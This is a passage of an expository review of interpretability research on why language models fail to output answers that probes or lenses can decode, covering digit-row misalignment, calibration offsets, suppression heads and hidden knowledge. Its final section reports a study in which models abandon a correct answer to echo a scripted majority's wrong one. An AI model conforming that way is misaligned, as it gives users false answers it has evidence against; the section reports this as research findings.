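A small cosine can also be enough for a useful readout. When Garcia fine-tuned the digit rows on counting examples, the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, still below the 0.032 that the paper describes as nearly orthogonal, but accuracy reached 51.5 per cent, compared with a baseline of 24.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on arithmetic left the cosine almost unchanged and reduced accuracy to 18.0 per cent.

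Garcia uses this contrast to explain how the misalignment arises. Training moves each row towards the states that usually precede its token, and digits mostly appear in contexts that don't involve counting, such as dates and lists. This is plausible. Garcia also claims that orthogonality is stable because the gradient along the count direction vanishes once a row is orthogonal to it, but orthogonality alone doesn't make that gradient zero. The gradient of the loss for token *t*'s row is (*P*(*t*) − *y<sub>t</sub>*)*h*, where *h* is the normalised state and *y<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if *t* is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Its component along the count direction averages to zero only if the model's errors on that digit are unrelated to the count.

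A further problem is that the cosine with each separate row doesn't measure what the choice between digits depends on. To choose the digit *k* closest to a count *c*, a linear readout can score each digit by −(*c* − *k*)². Expanding the square gives a term −*c*² that is the same for every digit and therefore cancels. Halving what remains gives

$$z_k = t\left(kc - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2\right)$$

where *t* sets the overall scale. The rows' components along the count direction only need to rise in equal steps from "1" to "9", and a constant part of the state can supply the other term. An average of absolute cosines can't detect such a pattern, because it ignores the sign of each cosine and its order among the digits.

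In Garcia's test on a related task, for example, the model had to find the largest number in a passage. The probe's average cosine with individual digit rows was 0.019, no better than chance, but its cosine with an axis that orders the digit rows by value was 0.088, well above chance. Comparing the count direction with this kind of axis would be more informative than comparing it with each row.

### Probe weights and the encoded direction

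A regression's weight vector can also differ from the direction in which the model encodes the value. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues discuss this problem for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). The regression's weights have to cancel unrelated variation as well as pick up the signal, so they can be large on entries that contain no signal.

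Suppose a state has two entries, (*c* + 10*n*, *n*), where *c* is the count and *n* is something unrelated, such as the passage's length. A probe with weights (1, −10) recovers the count exactly. But when the count rises by 1, the state moves along (1, 0), which has a cosine of about 0.1 with the probe's weights. If the margin depends only on the first entry, the count affects it even though the probe's weights are almost orthogonal to the row difference. The model may still answer wrongly, because a unit change in *n* changes the margin ten times as much as a unit change in *c*.

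The direction to compare with the output rows is the average change in the state when the count rises by 1. For a linear relationship, this is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

Garcia partly answers this objection by repeating the measurement with other kinds of probe in layers 31 to 35. One probe used the difference between average states, which is closer to *a* than regression weights are. Its cosine was 0.038, about three times the random baseline, although the paper describes it as near random. The count direction may therefore be weakly aligned with the digit rows.

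Another objection is that later layers can transform an early direction before it reaches the output. A low cosine between a layer 2 direction and the output rows is therefore weak evidence of what the 33 later layers will do with the count. In Qwen3-8B, the count can be decoded from the first few layers, which is not unusual. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports that a probe recovered symbol counts with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy from the first block of a small transformer, but notes that this doesn't prove that the output uses them.

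Garcia's best reply is that a classifier trained on the final-layer states identified the count with 100 per cent accuracy, while the model's own digit rows gave the right digit only 10 per cent of the time. So on these prompts the count is still linearly decodable at the end of the network, but the existing rows don't extract it.

Garcia also trained an affine map from each layer's states to the final states and read the result with the original digit rows. Accuracy was 25 per cent with four possible counts, the same as guessing. But the map is trained to reproduce final states from which the digit rows give the wrong count, so this result doesn't show whether the count was available.

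The main difficulty for Garcia's explanation is that the cosine is just as low when the model answers correctly. On more natural passages about birds, tools and other things, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7 per cent of the time, but the average cosine was 0.015, about the same as on the synthetic passages. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy seems to have been scored on the first number within 15 generated tokens, so the model may have written the digit at a later position than the one where Garcia measured the cosine.

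*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* independently supports Garcia's view that a readable count direction may not drive the output. Its edits to the count direction, described earlier, almost never changed the answer, even for counts in the range that the models usually get right. Replacing the whole final-layer state with one from another prompt did transfer that prompt's answer, even when the experimenters set the readable count back to its original value. Correct answers therefore used other directions in the final state, and those directions also carried numbers that the model had copied. However, these results also show that a model can count correctly without using its readable count direction.

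### Retrained rows as a new probe

The improvement from retraining the digit rows doesn't show that those rows caused the errors, because nine rows trained on labelled counts are a linear classifier of the final state. If the count is linearly decodable, retraining the rows should work whatever caused the errors. One could presumably also train the rows for "1" to "9" to indicate which animal a passage mentions, but that wouldn't mean the model had been computing the animal as its answer.

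When Garcia assigned the retrained rows to the wrong digits as a control, accuracy fell to about chance, so the gain depends on matching each row to its digit. In a second control, on the maths word problems of GSM8K, retraining rows raised accuracy only from 9.6 to 12.8 per cent. A probe couldn't decode the answers to those problems either, so a newly fitted classifier such as the retrained rows would be expected to fail.

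The retrained rows also worked only on the kind of prompt used to train them. Rows trained on natural passages scored 18.0 per cent on synthetic prompts, against 20.7 per cent for the original rows. Rows trained on synthetic prompts reduced accuracy in chat format from 91 to 45.6 per cent on familiar types of object. Garcia attributes this to the model storing the count in different directions for different prompt formats. If so, retraining fitted the rows to one format and did not repair a general connection between counts and digits.

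### Competition and routing

The results with longer rows suggest that the error has more than one cause. Tripling the length of every digit row can't change which of the nine digits scores highest, but it raised accuracy over the full vocabulary from 0 to 26.5 per cent, close to the 26.8 per cent that the model scored among the digits alone. So the original score of zero came from spaces, line breaks and other tokens outscoring every digit, while the gap between 26.8 per cent and the probe's accuracy came from the model choosing the wrong digit.

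Another test suggests that many of the measurements were taken at a position where the model wasn't about to write a digit. Across 2,000 prompts, the unmodified Qwen3-8B never produced a digit as its first token, but it produced one within eight tokens for 99.7 per cent of them. By the checks described earlier, the analyst should append the model's opening tokens to the prompt and measure just before the digit. The model may encode the count in the last prompt token's state but use a different state to write it.

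Retraining the rows made free generation worse: the model wrote no digit within eight tokens on any prompt. Garcia attributes this to a mismatch between the retrained rows and the states that occur during generation. A simpler explanation may be that the rows were trained only to separate the digits from each other, which left every digit with a low score relative to other tokens. When Garcia blocked every token except the digits, the model with retrained rows was right 59.2 per cent of the time.

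Retraining attention is a stronger test because it leaves the unembedding unchanged. Its success shows that the original digit rows can produce correct counts when earlier layers write different states. Changing either the states or the rows can fix a mismatch between them, so neither fix proves where the fault began.

Garcia interprets the result as a correction to routing, with attention now bringing the count into directions the output reads. A single-run comparison of retraining sites gives limited support for this. Retraining the query and value matrices gave 63.5 per cent in generation, compared with 87.0 per cent for the attention output matrices and 96.0 per cent for the MLPs. Garcia attributes the MLP result to a general gain in capacity, because the correct digit still ranked only 3,384th in the logit lens.

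But that lens result needs checking. Before retraining, the lens gave the correct digit a median rank of about 56,000 at layer 35, the last layer. In another analysis in the same paper, the correct digit ranks between 9th and 93rd in the unmodified model, depending on the count. At the last layer, a correctly applied lens reproduces the model's own ranking. Different prompts might explain the gap, but so might normalising twice or using the state before the last layer. Rebuilding the model's logits would show which explanation is right.

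The baselines vary just as widely. Unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.1, 7.2, 25.5 or 38.8 per cent in free generation on synthetic passages, depending on the prompt format and the number of tokens allowed. Garcia warns against comparing figures across these protocols. The 83.1 per cent score after retraining attention also combines animal counting with character counting and addition, while the 7.2 per cent baseline covers animal counting alone. Models retrained only on animal counting scored 94.5 to 97.0 per cent, so the improvement is still large.

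### Testing the direction directly

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by measuring how the model's own logits respond to the answer. Using prompts where the next token is the digit, the analyst averages the final states for each true count and estimates *a*, the change in the state per unit of count. With γ and *s* as the normalisation's learned weights and scale, the effect on digit *k*'s logit is

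$$b_k = w_k \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot a}{s}$$

If *b<sub>k</sub>* is about the same for every digit but other tokens' logits change, the count direction is orthogonal to the digits' margins. If almost no token's logit changes, the unembedding shrinks the direction. If *b<sub>k</sub>* rises steadily from "1" to "9", the count reaches the logits, so something else must explain the error.

To check whether the direction is dark, the analyst can calculate what share of the squared length of γ ⊙ *a* lies along the 5 per cent of the unembedding's singular directions with the smallest singular values. This calculation uses the unembedding without γ folded in. For a random direction, the share would be about 5 per cent. The formula for *b<sub>k</sub>* applies only to the final state. At an earlier layer, the analyst has to patch along *a* and run the remaining layers, because those layers may move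 the count into a direction that the output matrix reads.

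## When the answer reaches the logits but another token scores higher

Even if the correct answer affects the logits, the model will output another token if that token's logit is higher. Suppose the components that carry the answer add 2 to the answer's margin over a competing token. The total margin is still negative, and the model answers wrongly, if other components add 3 to the competing token's logit on this prompt, if a late component subtracts 2.5 from the answer's logit, or if the competing token starts with a lead of 3 on every prompt.

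### How often a losing answer is decodable

Ruscio and Thompson measured whether a losing answer can be decoded and how much more support it would need to win. They trained the readers on 1,500 questions separate from the 500 PopQA test questions, which ask for facts such as a person's birthplace or a book's author. They first tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion.

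They compared the answer's first token with up to eight decoys, the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys might be other cities, so detecting only that the answer is a city would not be enough to score it above them. The answer counts as decodable if its best score between 40 and 90 per cent of the network's depth is higher than any decoy's best score.

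The first reader was the logit lens. The second, similar to the tuned lens, used an affine map from each layer's state to the final state. The third was a probe that learned to pick the correct token over the decoys. The control was an identical probe trained with a randomly chosen candidate labelled as correct.

| Reader | Decodable failures, eight models | Decodable failures, five Qwen3 models |
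|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% | 26.8–33.4% |
| Affine map | 33.3–42.5% | 33.6–40.7% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% | 25.1–27.7% |
| Control probe | 10.0–14.9% | 11.5–13.5% |

Guessing among nine candidates would succeed 11 per cent of the time, and the control probe does about as well. The trained probe passes on about 30 per cent of failures, but some of those passes are also luck. If failures without usable information pass at the control's rate, the probe detected real information in about 16 to 23 per cent of failures in the first eight models. The other two readers have no control, and a common token may outscore rare decoys regardless of the question.

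The three decoding methods often gave different results for the same failure. Of the failures that either the logit lens or the affine map marked as decodable, both marked only 36 to 59 per cent. For the lens and the probe, the overlap was 25 to 35 per cent. All three methods marked 13.4 per cent of failures in Llama-3.1-8B as decodable, about three times the share expected if their results were independent. They must therefore be detecting some of the same information, but a claim that a particular answer was decodable still needs to name the method used.

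### Giving the correct answer more support

Let *h* be the normalised final state, *w<sub>a</sub>* the unembedding row for the answer token and *u<sub>a</sub>* the same row rescaled to length 1. The answer's logit is then

$$z_a = \pi_a\,\lVert w_a \rVert, \qquad \pi_a = h \cdot u_a$$

The row's length is fixed, so only π<sub>a</sub>, the answer's support, varies between prompts. For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson replaced this support with a target *T*, the median support of correct answers in the model's own successes:

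$$h' = h + (T - \pi_a)\,u_a$$

This edit put the correct first token ahead in 83.0 to 92.2 per cent of failures in the eight models. Random changes of the same size did so in at most 0.6 per cent. Setting the competitor's support to its typical level in successes worked in only 2.6 to 7.6 per cent of failures, perhaps because other wrong tokens often took the competitor's place. The researchers obtained these results after fixing the double-normalisation error.

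The edit was less effective in the smaller Qwen3 models. It put the correct token ahead in 47.0 per cent of failures in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 56.9 per cent at 1.7 billion, 75.1 per cent at 4 billion, 73.2 per cent at 8 billion and 85.4 per cent at 14 billion.

The rates also depend on the target. Setting it at the 25th percentile of support in successes instead of the median lowered the rates in the first eight models to between 31.9 and 81.7 per cent. Setting it at the 75th percentile raised them to between 94.4 and 98.4 per cent.

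These high rates do not show that the models had nearly produced the right answer. The researchers had to know the answer to make the edit, and giving a wrong answer the same support would presumably often make it win too. Applying the edit to a decoy would be a useful control. Ruscio and Thompson claim only that this much support is sufficient, and say that the edit doesn't identify the original cause of the error.

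### When the competitor stays ahead

Raising the answer's support can also raise the competitor's logit, because their unembedding rows usually overlap. After the edit, the competitor *b* leads the answer by

$$e = z_b + (T - \pi_a)(u_a \cdot w_b) - T\,\lVert w_a \rVert$$

Ruscio and Thompson call this the excess. Suppose the answer's row has length 1, its logit is 10, the competitor's logit is 12 and the overlap *u<sub>a</sub>* · *w<sub>b</sub>* is 0.3. With a target of 14, the answer's logit rises by 4 to 14, and the competitor's rises by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to 13.2. The excess is 13.2 − 14 = −0.8, so the answer now scores higher than the competitor.

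With a target *T* of 12.5, the answer's logit is higher than the competitor's original 12. But the competitor's logit has risen to 12.75, so it is still higher, with an excess of +0.25. The two logits are equal when *T* is about 12.86.

The excess was positive in 7.3 to 16.4 per cent of failures in the eight models and in 14.3 to 50.7 per cent in the Qwen3 models. Raising the answer's support repaired none of these failures. It can also fail when the excess is negative, because a third token may score higher than both, but this was rare. At most four failures per model in the first group and ten in the Qwen3 group had an excess of zero or less and still went unrepaired.

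This accuracy follows from the algebra, so it is not independent evidence for a theory of why models make mistakes. The formula still helps identify failures in which the competing token's score must also be lowered. Adjusting both tokens repaired another 1.0 to 7.9 per cent of failures in the eight models and another 4.4 to 20.3 per cent in the Qwen3 models.

### Why decodable failures were no easier to repair

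Ruscio and Thompson found that an edit raising the answer's support repaired errors less often when the logit lens could decode the answer. If a decodable answer were one that had almost won, the edit should have repaired those errors more often. They paired each decodable failure with an undecodable one that had a similar margin. The repair rate was lower for the decodable failures in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, although the difference was clearly above zero in only five. In Qwen3-4B, the edit repaired 49.6 per cent of the decodable failures and 80.3 per cent of the others.

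The fixed target may explain part of this. In the failure above, the answer has a logit of 10 and the competitor 12. A second failure, with logits of 12 and 14, has the same margin of −2. A target of 14 repairs the first failure, but in the second it raises the answer to 14 and the competitor to 14.6. The second answer started with a higher logit than the first, but it still loses because its competitor also started higher.

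In the Qwen3 models, decodable answers had more support than their matched counterparts, by 0.74 to 1.69 units. The excess was also positive more often, in 50 per cent of decodable failures in Qwen3-4B compared with 20 per cent of the others. But the researchers found no clear difference in the competitors' support. The rows differ in length and the margins match only approximately, so stronger competitors remain a possible but unestablished explanation.

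In these failures, decodable answers contributed to the output, but too little to give the answer the highest score. The researchers took 60 decodable failures per Qwen3 model and removed the answer's direction from the state at the layer where the logit lens read it most strongly. This lowered the final margin by 1.6 to 3.8 logits more than removing a random direction did. Some effect is expected because the residual stream carries earlier outputs forward, but the result shows that later layers had not fully cancelled the answer's direction.

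### The first token and the full answer

Ruscio and Thompson also applied the edit while the eight models generated their replies. The correct first token appeared in 82.7 to 92.5 per cent of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5 to 38.0 per cent.

In the Qwen3 models, the edit produced a correct full answer in 20.7 to 37.1 per cent of failures. The researchers also prevented the models from starting with punctuation or a line break in these tests. That restriction alone produced a correct full answer in 1.5 to 5.0 per cent of failures, so most of the gain came from the edit.

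When several possible answers share a first token, the model may still complete the wrong answer. The edit changes only the first step, and the model computes the later tokens from new states, so the first-token margin can't explain every error in a longer answer.

### Where the missing support comes from

Changing only a prompt's format can make a model fail on a fact it otherwise gets right. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such cases in each of the eight models, using formats such as "Question: … Answer:" and "Q: … A:". Three quarters of the way through the network, they copied the state at the last prompt token from the successful format into the failing one, then let the remaining layers run.

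The correct first token then ranked first in 55.6 to 88.9 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when the copied state came from another question. In most of these cases, the state entering the last quarter of the network already lacked the support for the correct token that the successful format supplied. The last layers could use that support when it was present, so suppression in those layers alone is unlikely to explain these errors.

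A constant preference for certain tokens could also leave the answer behind. To measure it, the researchers averaged the final state over all 500 questions and split each margin into two parts. With $\bar{h}$ as the average state,

$$M = \bar{h}\cdot(w_a - w_b) + (h - \bar{h})\cdot(w_a - w_b)$$

The first term is the margin from the average state, and the second is the effect of the particular question. The first term favoured the competitor in 66.9 to 82.1 per cent of failures across the eight models. The average state's logits tended to be higher for common tokens (correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with log frequency).

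This doesn't show that a preference for common tokens caused the errors. The competitor is the highest-scoring wrong token, so it is likely to have a high average logit anyway. Removing the direction most associated with frequency put the correct answer first in only 1.7 to 5.4 per cent of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 per cent for removing a random direction. In the Qwen3 models, it did no better than removing a random direction.

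### A constant preference for YES

A model's constant preference for one answer is easier to measure when every prompt has the same two possible answers. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of a logical argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were valid, and the other 600 were the valid ones with a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent.

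A linear probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. In Villuri and colleagues' test with longer written answers, visible features of the text predicted correctness as well as the probes did. Here the answer is always the single word YES, so it contains no such features.

They then subtracted the logit of "NO" from the logit of "YES" on every prompt. This yes/no margin had an AUC of 0.887, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. But the margin was positive on every prompt, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The information about validity had reached the logits, but it only changed how far YES scored above NO.

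The researchers corrected this by raising the threshold for answering YES from a margin of zero to about 2.93. For example, a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.4 both get YES under the original rule, but only the valid one does under the new rule. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent on argument structures that they had not used to choose the threshold. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same accuracy without any labelled examples, because half of the conclusions were known to be valid.

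The AUC shows why accuracy stopped near 81 per cent. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best accuracy that one threshold can achieve on a balanced set is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. For an AUC of 0.887, this is about 80 per cent. The threshold therefore recovered nearly all the accuracy that this margin could provide. The probe reached 89.8 per cent, so some of the information it used did not reach the yes/no margin.

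Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9 per cent. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have mainly removed the preference for YES, without making the model much better at judging the arguments.

The offset also explained differences in accuracy between prompts. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (ρ = −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance even if the margin ranked the cases well. A threshold fitted for one wording therefore may not suit another. When the offsets of two wordings differed by two standard deviations, using one wording's threshold for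 the other gave only 63 to 75 per cent accuracy.

The offset did not come from preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which had no preference training, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The base model with 4 billion parameters had almost none. Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic English tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the offset may differ on other tasks or in larger models.

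### Miscalibrated, misaligned or absent

Villuri and colleagues name the three causes that a probe and a margin can separate, and each calls for a different repair:

| Regime | Probe | Yes/no margin | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Works | Ranks cases well | One threshold on the margin |
| Misaligned | Works | At chance | A new readout of the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | No linear readout of the existing states |

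Qwen3-0.6B's errors on the logic task were mostly miscalibration, with some misalignment. The difference between the unembedding rows for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions about 75 per cent as well as the probe's direction did. In Qwen3-4B the two directions separated them equally well.

To test the "absent" case, Villuri and colleagues described to Qwen3-0.6B an ant moving around a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone gave no clue about the answer. The model again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests the model had barely computed the answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which indicates a mixture of partial computation and misalignment.

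The three regimes don't cover every failure. When the prompt labeled the two verdicts "A" and "B", Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse, so changing the threshold can't correct it. Villuri and colleagues attribute this to the model connecting the verdicts to the wrong labels.

An analyst could extend the threshold test to counting by subtracting each digit's average logit over a set of prompts in which all counts are equally common. Unlike lengthening all the digit rows by the same factor, this subtraction can change which digit scores highest. If accuracy on new prompts rises nearly to the probe's, a constant preference for certain digits explains most of the error. If accuracy stays near chance while the probe works, misalignment is more likely.

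### Correct intermediate predictions that late layers override

The correct answer may score highest at an intermediate layer but not at the last one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, produced this pattern by giving models classification examples with false labels, such as "sport" for every vegetable in the prompt.

"Overthinking the Truth" reports accuracy after each layer, measured with the logit lens. Accuracy was similar in the early layers whether the examples in the prompt were true or false, and then diverged. When the examples were false, the prediction after layer 16 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was more accurate than the final output on all but one dataset. Average accuracy over 14 datasets was 37.4 per cent for the full model and 47.7 per cent without the later layers.

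A constant preference for one label can't explain the fall. For tasks with two labels, the researchers compared each label's probability with its median over the dataset, which removes such a preference much as Villuri and colleagues' threshold does.

Attention caused most of the damage. Disabling only the late heads gave 47.6 per cent, while disabling only the late MLPs gave 38.0 per cent. Halawi and colleagues then identified five heads that attended to the false labels of similar examples. On average, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Disabling them reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9 per cent.

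The figure of 6.5 is a difference between two labels and could have come entirely from the heads raising the false one, so it doesn't show that they suppressed the correct answer. The prompts also steered the models towards the false labels, so the result doesn't show that late layers usually override correct answers. Removing the late layers had a smaller effect in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose only from 45.2 to 46.1 per cent.

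### Heads that lower a token's logit

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head that does lower the logits of specific tokens. This is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the heads that reduced the correct name's margin in Florencio and Barton's experiment. Its main function takes three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
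2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely to win.

The head's weights support this account. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. When restricted to copy suppression, the head kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on GPT-2's predictions for ordinary web text.

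On average, the head improves the model's predictions. But in the names task, the correct answer "Mary" is both in the prompt and strongly predicted, so the head lowers its logit. A negative contribution to the correct token can therefore be a side effect of a generally useful mechanism. The negative contribution also appears when the model answers correctly, so the analyst should check whether it is more negative when the model fails.

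Copy suppression can also affect ablation tests. If the analyst disables the heads that copy "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress and lowers the "Mary" logit by a smaller amount. McDougall and colleagues found that this head and one other negative head accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation after such an ablation.

The last layer may have a similar effect on recalled facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-2's last layer suppressed correct predictions when the model had to name a country's capital. The paper suggests that this prevents overconfidence, but calls its hypothesis about the last MLP anecdotal. Subtracting a fixed vector from the final state reduced the suppression, so part of the effect may have been a constant bias toward certain tokens.

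### Telling suppression from promotion of the competitor

The more recent *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applied the idea of late suppression to wrong answers. It tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Probes at the word's last token recovered the count with more than 80 per cent accuracy in most layers.

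The researchers then used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct count. This gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points to it and the last MLP about 8. The researchers conclude that these components suppress the correct answer.

But a widening gap doesn't require suppression. Suppose the lens assigns a probability of 0.06 to "1", 0.03 to the correct answer, "3", and the rest to other tokens. If a late layer adds 3 to the logits of both digits, their probabilities become 0.44 and 0.22. The gap grows from 3 to 22 percentage points, although the correct answer has become more likely and the difference between the two digits' logits hasn't changed. The researchers measured the gap only on prompts where the model answered wrongly, so it had to be positive at the end.

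Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", which could be a constant bias like Qwen3-0.6B's bias toward YES. Probe accuracy was also lower at the last prompt token than at the end of the word, so some information may not have reached the answer position.

The paper's patching experiment gives more direct evidence, because one head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer reduced the correct count's lead. But the researchers chose prompt pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the original prompt. Like head 10.7, this head may therefore lower the correct answer's score even when the model gets it right.

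To distinguish suppression from promotion, an analyst has to measure the two tokens separately. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) predicted that late MLPs would work mainly by suppressing the incorrect answer. Patching those MLPs changed the probability of the correct answer more than that of the incorrect one, and no MLP in layers 28 to 35 showed the large negative effect predicted.

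One head may also suppress an answer while a different head promotes another. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied how Gemma 3-12B-IT changes its answer when a prompt contains a negation. In one example, where the answer changes from "Red" to "Blue", a late head lowered the logits of variants of "Red" but raised those of words related to black, not "Blue". Undoing part of this head's change raised the original answer's log-probability by an average of 0.129 and lowered the new answer's by only 0.028. In this case, suppressing the original answer helps the model respond to the negation.

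A lack of suppression can also cause errors. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the names task through the training of Pythia models. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name in only 31.7 per cent of cases. Some heads had already learned to copy the repeated, incorrect name, and replacing their outputs with an average raised the margin by 0.80. At this stage the model's top prediction was usually neither name, so these figures describe a forced choice between the two.

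Early in training, the head that would later suppress the repeated name gave that name less than 1 per cent of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin inserted the fully trained version of this head into the early model and did the same in two larger models. This change produced 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement in the margin that the models achieved by the end of training. The correct name had scored lower than the repeated name in these models partly because no head was yet lowering the repeated name's logit.

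## What a decodable but unspoken answer shows about what the model knows

When a probe or lens finds a correct answer that the model didn't write, the model may have known the answer, but two weaker explanations also fit. The model may have some evidence for the answer, but too little to count as knowledge. Or it may have only the information needed to derive the answer, which the probe then combines.

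### What would favour each explanation

The case for hidden knowledge is strongest when the right answer comes out after a change that supplies no new facts. Moving the threshold in Villuri and colleagues' study brought out right yes/no answers from Qwen3-0.6B, and changing the prompt format in Ruscio and Thompson's study brought out the right answer for some facts. Neither result depended on a probe, so a probe can't be responsible for them. If the model can also use the same information in other tasks, it is reasonable to say it "knows" the answer.

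Weak evidence could explain the unspoken answer, because a state can favour the right answer without singling it out. Suppose a score puts the right answer above any given wrong one 80 per cent of the time, and the comparisons are independent. Against eight wrong answers, the right one comes first only 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 17 per cent, of the time. This explanation gains support if the answer ranks low under a lens, or if the model gives it only occasionally when sampled many times. It is compatible with Ruscio and Thompson's decodable answers, which contributed to the output but too little for the model to output them.

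The best example of a probe computing the answer itself comes from Darade and Thorat's small networks, where a probe could largely decode the quotient even before the networks were trained. A probe is likely computing the answer itself if it fails the controls described earlier and editing the decoded value never changes the model's answer. The explanation may differ from question to question, even for the same model.

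### Comparing hidden states with output scores

Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge by scoring candidate answers from the model's output probabilities and, separately, from its hidden states. Scores from the hidden states did better, by a relative gap of about 40 per cent. That could be a rise from 50 to 70 per cent or from 20 to 28, so the gap alone doesn't show how often a model has the answer.

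Scoring candidates is also easier than answering, because the candidates already include the right answer. A person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. A scorer trained on labelled answers also has information that the output probabilities lack, so the labels can account for part of any gap between the two.

Other evidence concerns made-up answers. Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes to recover correct answers when the model's output was a hallucination, according to a summary by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*

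Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much information is retained on the way to the output. They showed three vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then used linear probes to predict other facts about the image from the hidden states, from the tuned lens's scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer, or from the final logits. The table gives the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B on facts about the object named in the question, in computer-generated scenes.

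| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% | 100% | 89% |
| Tuned-lens scores for "Yes" and "No", all layers | 62% | 93% | 81% |
| Final logits of "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 37% | 56% |
| Final logits, as many values as the tuned-lens scores | 85% | 98% | 81% |
| Final logits, only the top 20 visible for each question | 48% | 64% | 67% |
| Guessing | 12% | 33% | 50% |

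The two answer logits reveal little beyond the answer, but a few dozen more logits reveal almost as much about the object as the hidden state does. This makes sense because each logit is a separate linear measurement of the final state. An answer missing from the text may therefore still be recoverable from the output scores.

The probe may be recovering the colour from the question instead of the image, since many questions name it. But the probes also predicted properties that the question didn't mention. More of the information about the rest of the scene was lost between the hidden states and the logits. Probes predicting the number of background objects had an average error of 0.60 using the best hidden state, 1.27 using the larger set of logits and 1.78 using the two answer logits, compared with a baseline of 2.00.

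Decodability can't be the test for hidden knowledge because too much information is decodable. For example, when a model is asked whether an image contains a sphere, the sphere's size is decodable and unspoken, just as a correct count can be, but nobody would say the model was withholding the size.

### A premise that remains after the answer changes

A model that gives up a correct answer under pressure is a harder case. *Silent Dissent* tested this with statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". The model first completed the statement alone. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asked the model to complete the statement again.

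The researchers used the Jacobian lens at the last prompt token to look for the intermediate step, here Spain, which nobody had mentioned. They measured the share of chosen layers in which "Spain" ranked among the top 100 tokens, then subtracted the same share for an unrelated country. They fixed the layers and hypotheses before collecting each model's test data. In a second version of the experiment, they hid the model's earlier answer from it.

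| Model | Switched to the wrong answer | Intermediate step, when it switched | Switched, earlier answer hidden | Intermediate step, when it switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Models could state the majority's answer while still representing a premise of their own. They could compute "Spain" from the question even when their earlier answer, "Madrid", was hidden, so they were not just deriving it from that answer.

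The result is also limited evidence about belief, because the question about the Sagrada Familia is still in the prompt, and a model may work out "Spain" whenever it reads that question, whatever it then answers. *Silent Dissent* therefore claims that the models represent the premise, not that they believe it. On average, the models that switched also represented the premise behind the other agents' answer, though not for the questions about capitals.

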